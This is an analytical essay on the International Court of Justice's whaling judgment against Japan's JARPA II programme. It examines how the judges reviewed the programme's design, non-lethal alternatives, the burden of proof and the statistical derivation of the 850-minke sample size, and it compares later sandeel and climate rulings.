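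These judges were right about what the parties had said, but that proves less than Owada thought. The standard of review is a question of law, so the Court did not need anyone's consent to choose one. A decision is also hard to separate from the design behind it. Greenwood found the permits uninformative because Japan had put the information in the Research Plan. A judge therefore has to read the plan to assess whether coherent reasoning supports a decision to kill 850 minke whales a year.

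The distinction matters more for implementation. A poor catch in 2010 cannot show that Japan decided unreasonably in 2005. But Japan issued new permits every year in identical terms, so what it had learned by 2010 is relevant to whether the next permit was reasonable.

The Court had little precedent for its choice. Yusuf found only one earlier case in which the Court had tested a decision for "objective and reasonable" grounds, a 2012 advisory opinion on an administrative matter at a United Nations agency. In the *Elettronica Sicula* case of 1989, about Italy's requisition of foreign property, the Court had used reasonableness as the opposite of "arbitrary", but "arbitrary" was a word in the treaty it was interpreting.

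Owada preferred the approach in *Costa Rica v. Nicaragua* (2009). Costa Rica had complained that Nicaragua's rules for boats on the San Juan River were unreasonable. The Court answered that the regulator has the primary responsibility for judging what is needed, and that a challenger must produce "concrete and specific facts". Owada took this to mean that the reasonableness test is meant to catch decisions that are arbitrary or clearly outside acceptable limits, and he thought Japan's legal position was analogous to Nicaragua's.

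The comparison is useful but not exact. Nicaragua had sovereignty over the river, but Japan had none over the waters where its fleet hunted, and it had joined a treaty under which governments manage whale stocks together. Keith's point about those governments' common interest is a good reason to give Japan less freedom than Nicaragua.

### Can judges assess a research design?

Owada also objected that a court of law is not professionally qualified to say what makes research sound. He asked whether the majority was judging reasonableness in a legal or a scientific context. If the context was legal, he argued, the treaty already left the matter mainly to the government's good faith. If it was scientific, the judges could not assess reasonableness without a technical examination that they should not attempt. Yusuf pointed out that specialists on the Scientific Committee had often disagreed about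 JARPA and JARPA II, as had the experts at the hearings.

Some questions about a research plan need careful reading more than scientific training. Judge Keith gave the example of Japan's higher minke target. Japan said that new objectives were a major reason for the increase, but it also stressed the need for continuity between the two programmes, and the new objectives did not appear clearly distinct from JARPA's later ones. Keith did not find it credible to maintain both arguments at once, a problem a judge can see without knowing marine biology. Nor does a judge have to choose between scientists when they agree. Judge Xue noted that experts for both sides accepted that the plan did not clearly explain its reasons for particular sample sizes.

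Other questions are harder for a judge, such as how small a change in pregnancy rates is worth detecting, or over how many years a scientist should look for it. Legal training doesn't help answer these, and a court that rejected a government's answer because it preferred another would be doing what Owada feared. His objection therefore applies to some possible grounds for a ruling, but not to every review of design. It is stronger the more the judges rely on their own scientific choices rather than on gaps and contradictions in the government's reasoning.

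### Why judges who applied similar tests disagreed

Judges who agreed on the standard could still disagree about the outcome. In *Dissenting opinion of Judge Bennouna*, Bennouna (2014) accepted the majority's test almost word for word but dissented because he thought the majority had not applied it. He wrote that they had mainly compared JARPA II with JARPA, rather than with JARPA II's own objectives, and had drawn conclusions from the increased use of lethal methods. He called their approach "impressionistic" and did not think a series of concerns could add up to the certainty needed to find a breach of international law.

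Bennouna also thought the Court had acted too soon. The Scientific Committee was conducting its first periodic review of JARPA II and would report shortly, so the judges had in a sense taken the place of the treaty's own bodies. Owada made the same complaint about timing. Waiting would have given the Court better information, but it might not have resolved the dispute, because the Committee had failed to agree about this programme before.

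Abraham would have ruled against Japan only if its methods were manifestly unsuitable for its stated objectives, or its sample size manifestly excessive for them. He accepted that the government's discretion over what counts as research was subject to review, so he did not adopt the most deferential standard. But the word "manifestly" makes his test close to the one Japan first argued for.

Abraham takes "for purposes of" to refer to the aims that a government is really pursuing, so he treats a gross mismatch between the design and the stated aims as evidence that those aims are not the real ones. The majority treated an unreasonable design as enough in itself to take the killing outside Article VIII. The sincere scientists who examine 20 whales when they need 250 fail the majority's test, but Abraham's reasoning gives a judge no good ground for condemning them, because nobody doubts what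 they are trying to do. His view fits the ordinary meaning of "purpose" better, but it would allow a well-meaning government to kill whales for a study that cannot work.

Keith's own test was whether the decision to grant the permit is "objectively justifiable", in the sense that coherent scientific reasoning supports it. He stressed that the decision need not be "justified". On this view, a judge who thinks the government chose badly can still uphold its decision if the evidence contains reasoning that could support it.

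That leaves the question of whose reasoning counts. Japan's expert, Walløe, told the Court that he did not really know how the Japanese scientists had calculated their sample sizes. By his own calculation, detecting a change in age at sexual maturity over six years would take about 900 whales. Abraham thought this calculation should have carried substantial weight. If "justifiable" means only that a competent scientist can defend the number, it should have counted heavily with Keith too. But Keith voted against Japan because he saw no evidence that its authorities had really considered the central elements of the programme.

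So he was also asking whether the government had done the thinking, not only whether somebody could defend the result. This is sensible, because if an expert can supply the reasoning years later, a government has little incentive to work out how many whales it needs before it starts killing them. But a court may then condemn a programme whose numbers were about right.

### Who had to explain JARPA II

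The majority's reply to the charge that it had acted as a scientific committee was that it had asked Japan only for an explanation. In paragraph 68 of the judgment, the International Court of Justice looked to the government that grants a permit to explain the objective basis of its decision.

This reply works well when a government gives no explanation, because a court can notice that a number has no reasons behind it without proposing a better number. It works less well when the government gives reasons and the judges find them weak. Bennouna pointed to the majority's statement that "weaknesses in Japan's explanation" gave weight to Australia's theory that Japan wanted to continue whaling without a pause. A judge who calls an explanation weak needs some idea of what a strong one would look like. Logic is enough to identify a contradiction, but a judge needs scientific advice to assess the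 choice of a statistical method, so in that case asking for an explanation does not avoid the scientific question.

Paragraph 68 also affects the burden of proof. Normally the party that asserts a fact must prove it. Xue cited a line of the Court's cases for that rule, including the 2010 judgment on pulp mills on the River Uruguay. Abraham thought the majority had reversed the rule by asking whether Japan "has demonstrated a reasonable basis" for its sample sizes and counting it against Japan when the evidence provided "scant analysis and justification". Owada likewise thought that Australia should have had to show, by credible evidence, that the programme was unreasonable. A commentary on Owada's dissent, published on the international law blog Völkerrechtsblog, argues that criticisms of the programme could decide the case only because the Court had quietly reversed the burden of proof.

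On a milder reading of the paragraph, Australia still had to prove its case, and Japan's failure to produce its calculations was part of the proof. Lawyers distinguish the duty to produce evidence from the burden of persuasion, which determines who loses when the evidence is missing or evenly balanced. Only Japan knew how it had chosen its numbers, so it was sensible to ask Japan for the calculations. If Japan could easily have produced them and did not, the judges could draw conclusions from that.

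The result only partly fits this reading. On several points nobody could say how Japan had reached its figures, though Walløe's evidence suggested that the main figure might be defensible anyway. If Australia had carried the full burden of persuasion, the missing explanations should have weakened its case, but in practice they counted against Japan. The burden shifted only on the link between JARPA II's objectives and the killing of whales. The majority accepted that the program was broadly scientific research without demanding much from Japan.

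The majority could have defended this shift more openly. A party that relies on an exemption usually has to show that it qualifies. Australia could easily prove that Japanese ships were killing whales while the catch limit was zero, and Japan then needed Article VIII to make the killing lawful. So it matters whether the Article is an exception. If Owada was right that research permits are an ordinary part of the treaty, Japan was using a normal power and Australia should have had to prove the misuse. If Greenwood was right to call the provision a shield, it is reasonable to expect Japan to show that it covered the whaling.

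The duty to co-operate with the Commission, which Japan did not deny, also supports the majority. Greenwood thought it required a government to give the Scientific Committee enough information for a meaningful review and to take account of the outcome, though not to follow the Committee's advice. A government that owes scientists this much can hardly object to giving a court the same reasons. The duty helps fill the gap left by the WTO comparison, although it is less definite than an express requirement to carry out a risk assessment.

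Xue divided the burden of proof more clearly than the majority did. She presumed that the activities were research, which left Australia to prove otherwise, but she required Japan to prove how it had calculated its sample sizes and did not accept the subject's technical complexity as an excuse. Each side then has to prove what it is better placed to know. The majority did nearly the same in practice, and saying so would have answered part of Abraham's complaint. He would still have objected that doubts are not proof, because he thought the presumption of good faith covered the sample sizes too.

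### Scientific evidence in two later cases

In 2025 an arbitral tribunal reviewed ecosystem modelling in a dispute over sandeels, small fish that puffins and other seabirds eat. The United Kingdom had closed English waters in the North Sea, and all Scottish waters, to sandeel fishing from March 2024. The European Union challenged the closures under the Trade and Cooperation Agreement, which has governed the two sides' relations since Brexit. The agreement requires such measures to be based on the best available scientific advice, and requires governments to have regard to whether they are proportionate. Part of the British evidence came from a model that estimated how much seabirds and other predators would gain if the fishing stopped, and the European Union objected to how British scientists had used it.

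Penelope Ridings, who had been New Zealand's agent in the whaling case, chaired the tribunal. In its ruling of 28 April 2025 the tribunal accepted that the closures had the scientific basis the treaty required, despite imperfections in the modelling. It let the Scottish closure stand but found against the United Kingdom over English waters, where the government had not had proper regard to proportionality. The government had not adequately weighed the English closure's effect on the fishing access that the treaty gave European boats during a transitional period.

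The tribunal was therefore fairly lenient about the model and stricter about whether the government had considered the factors the treaty required. Keith had made a similar distinction when he objected that Japan had not even addressed central matters. But the sandeel tribunal had an easier task than the whaling judges, because its treaty specified both the scientific standard and the factors a government must weigh.

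The International Court of Justice considered science and state discretion again in its July 2025 advisory opinion on climate change. It treated the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change as the best available science, so it did not have to choose between rival experts. Under the Paris Agreement, each government sets its own target for cutting emissions, but the Court held that this discretion is limited. A target must reflect the government's highest possible ambition and be capable of contributing adequately to the agreed temperature goal. The government must also prepare it with due diligence, which the Court described as a stringent standard.

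The climate opinion, like the whaling judgment, leaves the government a choice and sets an objective limit on it. But the Paris Agreement itself sets the goal, whereas Japan wrote the objectives against which the Court measured JARPA II. Because the Court was not judging any particular state's conduct in the climate opinion, it did not have to examine the modelling behind any government's target or decide who would have to prove it inadequate.

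## The duty to consider non-lethal methods

The International Court of Justice rejected Australia's argument that scientists may kill whales only as a last resort. But it did expect Japan to have examined whether non-lethal methods would work, and it saw no evidence that Japan had done so. The judges only had to determine whether Japan had looked into the alternatives, not whether each one works.

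### The rule that the Court rejected

Australia relied on three texts from the International Whaling Commission. In Resolution 1986-2, the Commission recommended that governments consider whether non-lethal techniques could practically achieve the research objectives. Annex P, the 2008 guidelines, contains a similar request. Under the much stricter Resolution 1995-9, governments should permit killing only "in exceptional circumstances", for critically important questions that neither existing data nor non-lethal techniques can answer.

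Australia argued that these texts determined what Article VIII means. Under the general rules for interpreting treaties in the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a court takes account of any later agreement between the members about a treaty's meaning, and of later practice that establishes such an agreement. But the Commission had adopted only the first two texts by consensus, and they made only a weak request. Japan had not accepted the stronger rule, which was adopted without consensus.

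New Zealand argued that a government may allow killing only if scientists cannot achieve equivalent objectives without it. This argument relied on the same texts as Australia's, and the Court rejected both. It held that a permit can fall within Article VIII even if the programme kills whales when non-lethal alternatives are available.

### What the alternatives can measure

According to the Australian Antarctic Division, Australia and others had by then built up a large body of research using satellite tags, biopsies, photographs and acoustic tracking. The most detailed case against relying on such methods came from the Institute of Cetacean Research, which held the JARPA II permits. Three of its scientists, Ohsumi, Goto and Otani, in *Necessity of combining lethal and non-lethal methods for whale population research*, went through JARPA's research items one by one. This is the 2007 paper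 that Japan later cited to the Court. The table is based mainly on their assessment:

| Method | What it can measure | Limits for Antarctic minke whales |
|---|---|---|
| Sighting survey: observers count whales from a ship | Abundance | Gives no sample from the whale |
| Biopsy: a dart takes a little skin and blubber | Genetic identity, and so which stock a whale belongs to | Hard to collect in large numbers over the whole area; poor for age and sexual maturity |
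| Satellite tag | Migration routes and breeding grounds | JARPA's scientists tried it; Japan told the Court that it was not practical for this species |
| Photographs | The life of a recognisable individual over many years; rough body condition | Minke whales look alike and are very numerous; estimates of fatness are inaccurate |
| Faeces | Which prey a whale has eaten, from DNA | Crews seldom see it and it disperses quickly; it does not show the proportions of prey |

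Ohsumi and colleagues also ruled out some more obvious non-lethal methods. Whales drown under anaesthetic, so scientists cannot sedate and examine them. Stranded whales are unlikely to be typical of healthy ones. Biopsy crews usually work from small boats, which are dangerous in rough seas.

Existing data were another alternative to lethal sampling. Alan Boyle, counsel for Japan, told the International Court of Justice that old data can show only the past, whereas JARPA II was meant to detect changes as they occurred. He added that Australia had produced no evidence that existing data would be enough. This is a fair answer for a monitoring programme, but it does not explain why collecting new data required killing whales.

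Most of the limits in the table are matters of degree, so they can be measured. A trial can measure how slow biopsies are, and scientists can compare the error in age estimates from skin samples with the precision their study needs. Japan also argued about degree when it said that some non-lethal data would be of lower quality, or would take "unrealistic" amounts of time and money to collect. It needed to compare the methods to support that claim.

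### Why some killing was reasonable

Other data can be collected only from dead whales. Both sides agreed that scientists cannot examine internal organs or stomach contents by non-lethal means, and Australia accepted that research sometimes requires killing. But Australia's experts questioned whether this particular information was worth having. They doubted the reliability of ages read from ear plugs, and saw little value in opening more stomachs when scientists already knew what these whales ate. Japan's expert, Walløe, disagreed.

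The judges treated this as a difference of scientific opinion and did not resolve it. They concluded that lethal methods were not unreasonable in themselves for JARPA II. This follows from their refusal to judge the merit of a programme's objectives. If a government may choose to study what whales eat, and a full answer requires examining their stomach contents, a court cannot object to killing some whales.

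Boyle supported the point with a comparison to fisheries. Scientists who advise on catch limits routinely kill fish to monitor their age, length and breeding condition. He argued that if JARPA II was not research, neither was much of the work behind fishing quotas. The comparison helps to show that age data have a recognised use, but it cannot show how many whales a particular study needs.

A government could exploit this part of the ruling by always choosing to measure something inside the animal, but needing an organ justifies killing only for research that depends on that organ. Japan called lethal sampling "indispensable" only for its first two objectives, monitoring the ecosystem and modelling competition between species. For the third, tracing stock boundaries, it planned to use genetic and biological markers from whales it was killing anyway, and biopsies from larger species. So even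 on Japan's account, some of the work could use tissue from living whales. The remaining question was whether using such methods more could reduce the number of whales killed.

### Three reasons for a feasibility analysis

The Court held that the Research Plan should have included some analysis of this question, for three reasons.

First, the Commission had asked governments to consider non-lethal methods, and Japan accepted that it owed such recommendations "due regard". A government that owes a recommendation due regard must consider it seriously but may decide not to follow it.

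Second, Japan said that it used lethal methods no more than it considered necessary. It described this restraint as scientific policy and denied that the ICRW required it. The judges did not treat the policy as binding, but they reasoned that a government can know it is killing no more whales than necessary only if it has done some analysis. A less scrupulous government could avoid this argument by promising no restraint, but would find it harder to explain the scale of its hunt.

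The third reason was technical progress. Australia's experts, Mangel and Gales, described major advances in non-lethal techniques over the previous 20 years and how JARPA II might use them. Yet Gales wrote in *Statement of Mr Nick Gales* that Japan's lethal methods had remained essentially the same for more than 25 years. JARPA II roughly doubled the target for minke whales and added two other species, and the Court thought it obvious that a plan for such extensive killing should examine whether newer techniques could help.

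### The two documents

None of the Japanese scientists who had designed JARPA II testified. One judge therefore asked Japan what analysis of non-lethal methods it had made before setting each year's sample sizes, and how that analysis had affected the targets. Japan referred to two documents.

The earlier one was a single page from the Scientific Committee's 1997 interim review of JARPA, summarising members' opposing views on whether research into stock structure required killing. It was not a study by Japan, and it predated the Research Plan by eight years. It also addressed only the third objective, stock structure, while Japan's claim that killing was indispensable concerned the first two.

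Japan said that this page was the basis for the Research Plan's section on why lethal methods were necessary. That section has two short paragraphs. In one, Japan noted that the 1997 meeting had already discussed the matter. In the other, it stated that non-lethal methods alone could not provide data on age and stomach contents. Elsewhere in the plan, Japan dismissed large-scale offshore biopsy sampling as inefficient but gave no figures.

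Australia had conceded that non-lethal methods alone could not provide stomach contents. The judges asked whether Japan had considered combining a smaller kill, especially of minke whales, with more non-lethal sampling. They found no evidence that it had, in 2005 or later, and Japan did not explain why. Yet Boyle argued at the hearings that non-lethal data on fin and humpback whales could still improve existing ecosystem models, although the fleet had killed only 18 fin whales and no humpbacks. A combination was therefore at least worth studying.

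The second document was the paper by Ohsumi and colleagues, written two years after the Research Plan and about JARPA rather than JARPA II. The Court said that it gave only conclusions in summary form, "without any analysis". That is a little harsh, because the three scientists gave a reason for each research item and cited work on estimating age from DNA, on hormones in faeces and on testing blubber for pregnancy. But each reason is just a line or two long, and they did not estimate how many biopsies a crew could collect in a season or how much error in age a study could tolerate.

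They cited a study that had determined pregnancy from the blubber of minke whales, but rejected biopsies partly because these do not reveal the gestation period. To calculate a pregnancy rate, scientists need to know which mature females are pregnant, not how long the pregnancy lasts. They also objected that it is hard to collect enough samples and to tell from a biopsy whether a female is mature. These objections may be sound, but there was no feasibility study to test how serious the problems were.

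### Recovering the cost

Ohsumi and colleagues wrote that long research programmes in the open sea are almost impossible to fund without recovering some of the cost. Selling the by-products of lethal research recovers most of it, so they considered lethal methods "more desirable". They also called non-lethal methods "prohibitively expensive" for some of JARPA's objectives.

Ohsumi and colleagues gave no figures for comparing the costs, however, and a comparison could favor either method depending on whether it counts income from the meat. Suppose a season of biopsies costs $10 million, while a season of lethal sampling costs $15 million and brings in $12 million from meat. Biopsies are the cheaper way to do research, but meat sales reduce the net cost of the lethal season to $3 million, so a finance ministry would prefer it. Without figures, a reader cannot tell whether non-lethal research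 was too expensive in itself or only looked expensive beside a method that earned money.

If biopsies could replace some of the killing, the $12 million would not be a valid reason to reject them under the Court's rule on funding. The Court concluded that the paper suggested a preference for killing because of the funds it provided.

The paper is indirect evidence of Japan's reasons in 2005, because three scientists wrote it later about a different programme. But Japan had offered it as its own analysis, and it is consistent with what Walløe said about funding.

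### How a recommendation became a duty

The Court combined several points, none of which would have been enough alone:

1. The Commission's recommendations do not bind governments.
2. Every member has a duty to co-operate with the Commission and its Scientific Committee, and should therefore give due regard to recommendations that call for an assessment of non-lethal methods.
3. Japan said that it killed no more whales than it considered necessary, which implied that it had made some assessment.
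4. When a judge asked for the assessment, Japan could not produce an adequate one.

The second point matters most. All three governments recognised the duty to co-operate, though the Court did not tie it to a particular article of the ICRW. In a separate opinion published by the International Court of Justice (2014), Judge Cançado Trindade wrote that the Commission makes recommendations under Article VI and that governments have to consider them in good faith. He noted that several of these recommendations concerned non-lethal methods.

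The Court found the lack of analysis "difficult to reconcile" with Japan's obligation to give due regard and with its claim of restraint, and counted this against the programme when deciding whether the design was reasonable. It did not find a separate breach of that obligation, or say whether this failure alone would have been enough to invalidate the permits.

### A government that rejects every alternative

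Suppose a government wants to know the age at which minke whales become sexually mature. Before it issues permits, its scientists spend two seasons testing non-lethal methods. They approach 200 whales and obtain 30 biopsies. Their age estimates from skin samples are wrong by six years on average, but the study needs ages to within one year. Satellite tags provide no information on maturity. The scientists publish these results, reject every non-lethal method and propose to kill whales for their ear plugs and ovaries.

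This government has done what the Court asked. Australia might call an expert who believes a better dart would have doubled the number of biopsies. The judges would have to decide whether the expert was right under a last-resort rule, but the Court's approach allows the government to rely on a reasonable study even if other scientists would have concluded otherwise.

The study limits what the government can say later, even though the government conducts it and then kills the whales anyway. That limit counts against Gogarty and Lawrence's complaint that states can define their own obligations, which this example may seem to support. If the 30 biopsies successfully identified the whales' stocks, the government cannot cite stock structure as a reason to kill more animals. If its figures show that biopsies failed only because the crew had one small boat, critics can ask why it did not send three.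 And because the Court looked for analysis in later years as well as in 2005, the government could not rely on the same trial indefinitely while the techniques improved.

The duty does less to constrain a government that decides first and then commissions a study to support its decision. A judge can detect this if the study ignores obvious options or contradicts itself, but a competent study written for a bad reason would probably pass. The Court's general approach to motive has the same result.

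### Recommendations by the back door

Boyle told the Court that the resolutions and guidelines "offer only guidance" and that nobody should read them as treaty texts. He objected especially to taking requirements from resolutions that the Commission had passed over Japan's opposition.

This objection has some force, because two safeguards on Schedule amendments, the three-quarters majority and the right to object, do not apply to recommendations. If a government can lose its exemption partly because it ignored a recommendation, a majority might use resolutions to impose limits that it could not impose by amendment.

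However, the Court drew from the recommendations only a duty to consider non-lethal alternatives. If the Commission recommended ending all lethal research, a government that owed the recommendation due regard would have to consider stopping, but could continue if it had good reasons.

Japan had also chosen Annex P as its own standard. Boyle called it the only agreed guidance on what the Commission expected from a research programme, and asked the Court to judge JARPA II by it. He relied on its generous list of permitted objectives, but the same document calls for an explanation of why non-lethal methods are insufficient. It seems fair to hold the Research Plan to this requirement even though Annex P dates from three years after the plan, because the Commission had made a similar request by consensus in 1986 and Japan itself wanted the Court to apply the later text.

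The Court's other two reasons do not depend on recommendations. Even if the Commission had never mentioned non-lethal methods, Japan would still have claimed that its killing was necessary, and those methods would still have improved. A court judging whether a plan to kill hundreds of whales a year is reasonable would want to know whether anyone had considered killing fewer. Japan could also meet the request. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan's *Main items pointed out by the IWC’s Scientific Committee* lists verifying the feasibility of non-lethal methods among its planned responses to the Committee after the judgment.

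Boyle's objection would be stronger in a case that depended on the recommendations alone. The Court did not say whether a resolution passed over a government's opposition deserves as much regard as one adopted by consensus, or how thorough an analysis must be. If a majority recommended a long list of costly studies, a government that skipped some of them could not tell from this judgment whether its permits were at risk.

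## How Japan set its sample sizes, and why the Court found them unjustified

After accepting that JARPA II could reasonably involve killing some whales, the judges had to consider how many. Japan derived its yearly targets of 850 minke, 50 fin and 50 humpback whales from statistical calculations that Australia largely accepted. But the two governments disagreed about the values Japanese scientists had used in those calculations and how the scientists had turned the results into a single number for each species.

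### Why a small trend takes many whales

Japan wrote in the Research Plan that it had calculated the minke sample sizes for biological quantities to detect changes over the years, rather than to reach a given precision in any one year. A change is harder to establish than a level in a single year, because chance differences between the whales sampled in different seasons can hide it.

Suppose 90 per cent of mature female minke whales are pregnant and scientists examine 100 of them a year. Even if the true rate stays the same, they may find 87 pregnant in one season and 93 in the next, because the 95 per cent margin of error is about six points either way. If the true rate falls by 1.5 points a year, samples from two seasons will not reveal the decline. The rate will have fallen by 7.5 points by the sixth season and by 16.5 points by the twelfth, and the larger drop is much harder to mistake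 for chance.

A textbook formula gives the number of females, *n*, that scientists must examine each year to detect a straight-line trend in a proportion:

*n* = 12 × *z*² × *p*(1 − *p*) ÷ (*d*² × (*T*³ − *T*))

Here *p* is the starting proportion, *d* the change per year and *T* the number of yearly samples. The value of *z* depends on how sure the scientists want to be, and is about 2.8 if they accept a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm and want an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real trend. Detecting a fall of 1.5 percentage points a year from 90 per cent then requires about 180 females a year over six years, but only about 22 a year over twelve.

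Doubling the period cuts the yearly sample to about an eighth. The total change is twice as large, which divides the sample by four because the sample falls with the square of the change. The scientists also have twice as many yearly samples, which halves the number of whales they need in each. For a fixed period, halving the yearly change they want to detect quadruples the sample. Raising the chance of noticing a real trend from 80 to 90 per cent adds only about a third to the sample.

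Such methods were well established when Japan designed JARPA II. Boveng and Bengtson, discussing yearly monitoring in the Antarctic, cite 1987 work by Gerrodette on linear trends and by Nam on proportions.

### Five steps from objectives to a target

From Japan's evidence, the International Court of Justice reconstructed how the scientists had arrived at a target:

1. They listed the research items that bore on the programme's objectives, such as pregnancy rate.
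2. They chose a way to measure each item, such as reading a whale's age from its ear plugs.
3. For each item that required dead whales, they calculated how many would be enough. The answer varied with the accuracy they wanted, the size of the change and the research period.
4. They picked one sample size, or a range, from these results.
5. They picked a single target for each species in the light of all its research items.

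On the first two steps, Australia disputed whether the data were worth having and whether collecting them required killing whales. It did not challenge the equation or the calculations in step three, and both sides accepted that scientists have to choose a research period and a rate of change. The dispute over numbers concerned steps four and five.

In his written report for Australia, *An Assessment of Japanese Whale Research Programs Under Special Permit*, Mangel (2011) called the reasoning behind the sample sizes "vague, unclear, and at times simply wrong". In court he complained more specifically that "a range is given and then a particular number is picked" without explanation. Japan replied that it had followed the Scientific Committee's norms, and that the Committee had never raised a specific concern about the sample size. The Committee's silence is weak evidence that the sample size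 was justified, since the Committee usually takes no position when its members disagree.

The pregnancy rate shows what Mangel meant. Japan's scientists calculated the yearly number of minke whales for two research periods, two starting rates and several rates of change. These are their figures for a falling rate, with the fall in percentage points a year:

| Research period | Starting rate | 1 point | 1.5 points | 2 points | 2.5 points | 3 points |
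|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 years | 80% | 2,544 | 1,089 | 591 | 369 | 249 |
| 6 years | 90% | 1,617 | 663 | 348 | 210 | 138 |
| 12 years | 80% | 312 | 132 | 72 | 45 | 30 |
| 12 years | 90% | 213 | 87 | 45 | 27 | 18 |

The figures roughly follow the textbook formula. Detecting a fall of 1.5 points from a starting rate of 90 per cent requires 663 whales if the research lasts six years and 87 if it lasts twelve, a ratio of 7.6, compared with 8.2 under the formula. In six years of research, detecting a fall of 1 point requires 1,617 whales and detecting a fall of 2 points requires 348, a ratio of 4.6, compared with 4 under the formula. The sample sizes are larger than the formula's, probably because a fleet that takes whales at random also kills males, as well as females too young to breed.

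Japan assumed a starting rate of 90 per cent and a period of six years. To detect a fall of 1 to 1.5 points, it recommended a sample of between 663 and 1,617 whales a year. A sample of 348 a year would have been enough to detect a fall of 2 points, and 87 a year would have been enough to detect a fall of 1.5 points over twelve years. Choosing between these sample sizes requires more than mathematics, because it depends on a judgement about how small a change matters and how soon it needs to be detected.

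### Six research items and one minke target

Japan based the minke target on six research items, and gave these figures in the Research Plan:

| Research item | What Japan wanted to detect | Minke whales a year |
|---|---|---|
| Age at sexual maturity | A yearly change of 0.1 years | 1,288 |
| Pregnancy rate | A yearly fall of 1 to 1.5 points | 663 to 1,617 |
| Blubber thickness | A yearly change of 0.5 mm | 818 to 971 |
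| Effects of pollutants | Signs of disease in about 10 per cent of whales | 864 |
| Mixing of two stocks | A shift as large as the one in 1996/97 | About 900 |
| Population trend from DNA | Fathers of the foetuses found in killed whales | At least 800 to 1,000 |

Japan noted that the lowest figure was 663 but most of the others were between 800 and 1,000, so it set the target at 850, plus or minus 10 per cent. It later told the Court that this number gave reasonable accuracy overall without harming the stock.

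Some of these figures, including the one for pollutants, depend on choices that Japan did not explain alongside them. If 10 per cent of whales have a condition, the margin-of-error formula from the invented pregnancy study gives exactly 864 whales for a margin of two percentage points, but only 384 for a margin of three. Japan stated the 10 per cent in its section on sample sizes, but did not state a margin there.

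The figure for stock mixing is higher than a study of mixing alone would have needed, because such a study could have taken whales only from the one sector where the two stocks meet. Japan's scientists calculated that they needed about 300 whales from that sector. About a third of the minke whales in each year's research area were there, so a catch of 900 spread over the whole area would include 300 from that sector.

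The DNA method was still experimental. Scientists take DNA from a foetus and its mother, then look for the father among the other whales killed. The fewer matches they find, the larger the population they estimate. Norway had examined 288 pairs of mothers and foetuses against a register of 3,301 whales and identified five possible fathers. This gave an estimate of 38,400 males, which Japan described as imprecise.

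Japan did explain its choice for age at sexual maturity. This age had fallen by 0.2 years annually during commercial whaling and had since levelled off. Japan wanted to know when it would begin to rise and expected the rise to start slowly, so it set out to detect a change of 0.1 years. That required 1,288 whales, while a change of 0.2 years would have required only about 320. The judges thought this item was arguably an exception to the general lack of explanation, and found no comparable reasoning for the other five.

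Yet the target was too small by the one calculation that Japan had explained. That calculation required 1,288 whales to study changes in the age at maturity, which Japan had called "very important", but even the target's upper limit was far lower, at 935. The Court did not mention this shortfall.

For blubber thickness, Japan used the rate of change it had seen in the past and made no allowance for a slow start. Making the same allowance as for age at maturity would have raised the sample size for blubber thickness to between 3,300 and 3,900 whales. Japan did not give a biological reason alongside the figures for treating the two quantities differently, though there may be one.

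### Did Japan start from 850?

Australia argued that Japan wanted about 850 minke whales a year for funding and commercial reasons, and then "retro-fitted" the research by choosing values that produced roughly that number.

The judges thought that the missing explanations stood out more because the unexplained choices consistently led to about 850 whales, and that this lent support to Australia's contention that Japan had chosen the research period and the rate of change to fit a total fixed in advance. They did not find that Japan had done so.

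The history of JARPA gives Australia's theory some further support. In 1987, Japan first proposed taking 825 minke whales a year. It then reduced the number to 300 and lengthened the programme, and it later told the International Court of Justice that the longer period had allowed accurate results with smaller samples. So Japan already knew how to reduce the yearly kill when, eighteen years later, it returned to a number close to its first one. The Court recorded the 1987 proposal but did not draw this inference.

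However, Japan's scientists published a figure of 1,288 for one of their most important research items, which they would probably not have done if they had been carefully working backwards from 850. Starting from a total can also be reasonable. A survey team with money for 850 interviews can work out the smallest change they would detect, and go ahead if that is precise enough to be useful. Japan could have defended its target in a similar way, starting from the number of whales the stock could sustain losing, but it would have had to say so and show why fewer whales would not be enough. Instead it told the Court that it had calculated the sample sizes from "carefully selected parameters".

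The experts disagreed less than the governments that had called them. Walløe conceded that Japanese scientists had not always explained their sample sizes clearly. He thought the minke target was "of the right magnitude", based on his own calculations, which the Court did not receive. Mangel testified that a smaller catch could achieve nearly the same accuracy, and that a larger margin of error might be acceptable, depending on the hypothesis. The Court noted that Japan had not refuted this testimony.

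How much accuracy is lost depends on the size of the cut. With 600 whales instead of 850, the margin of error is 19 per cent wider, and with 425 it is 41 per cent wider. Scientists cannot say how accurate an estimate has to be unless they know what they will do with it, so Mangel's remark about the hypothesis is the more important part of his evidence.

### Why six years?

Japan used a six-year period for minke whales without explaining the choice in the Research Plan. In its written pleadings, it gave two reasons in connection with age at sexual maturity. The first was that the fleet visited each part of the research area in alternate seasons, so six years would provide three samples from each part, and Japan considered a trend based on only two samples "highly uncertain". This reason is sound, since a straight line fits any two points perfectly, but it supports twelve years as well as six.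 The second was that Japan wanted to detect changes "as promptly as possible", which favours a shorter period. Japan then needed to explain why getting an answer in six years instead of twelve was worth killing so many more whales each year.

At the hearings, Japan first suggested that the six-year period matched the Scientific Committee's six-year review of JARPA II. It then withdrew this explanation and said the period matched the review cycle of the Revised Management Procedure, the Commission's formula for catch limits. Walløe gave the same explanation as the second one, but also called the period "arbitrary".

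The connection with the catch formula is weak. The formula uses only past catches and the results of sighting surveys, as Mangel had explained in his written report. Japan disputed that the formula could work with so little data and hoped to improve it, so faster biological results might have been useful. But that would not explain why scientists had to detect each trend within a single review cycle.

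The judges found no basis for calling six years unreasonable, but they objected that Japan had not explained the choice in its plan and had given no consistent reason for it in court.

A longer period would have reduced some of the figures. Over twelve years, the pregnancy study needed 87 whales a year instead of 663. By the textbook formula, age at maturity would have needed about 160 and blubber thickness between 100 and 120. The figure for pollutants would have stayed at 864 because it measures a level, not a trend. Japan could have relied on pollutants, but it would have had difficulty presenting them as the main reason for a kill it had justified by competition between species.

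### Fifty fin whales and fifty humpbacks

Japan based its sample sizes for the two larger species only on pregnancy rate and age at sexual maturity, using a twelve-year period for both. The Research Plan acknowledged that six years would be preferable because the reviews were six years apart, but said this would require large samples. Converting Japan's twelve-year figure for age at maturity to a six-year period with the textbook formula gives roughly 1,000 whales of each species a year. Japan called the longer period a "precautionary approach". At the hearings it added that it did not need faster results for these species, since nobody was yet considering catch limits for them under the Revised Management Procedure.

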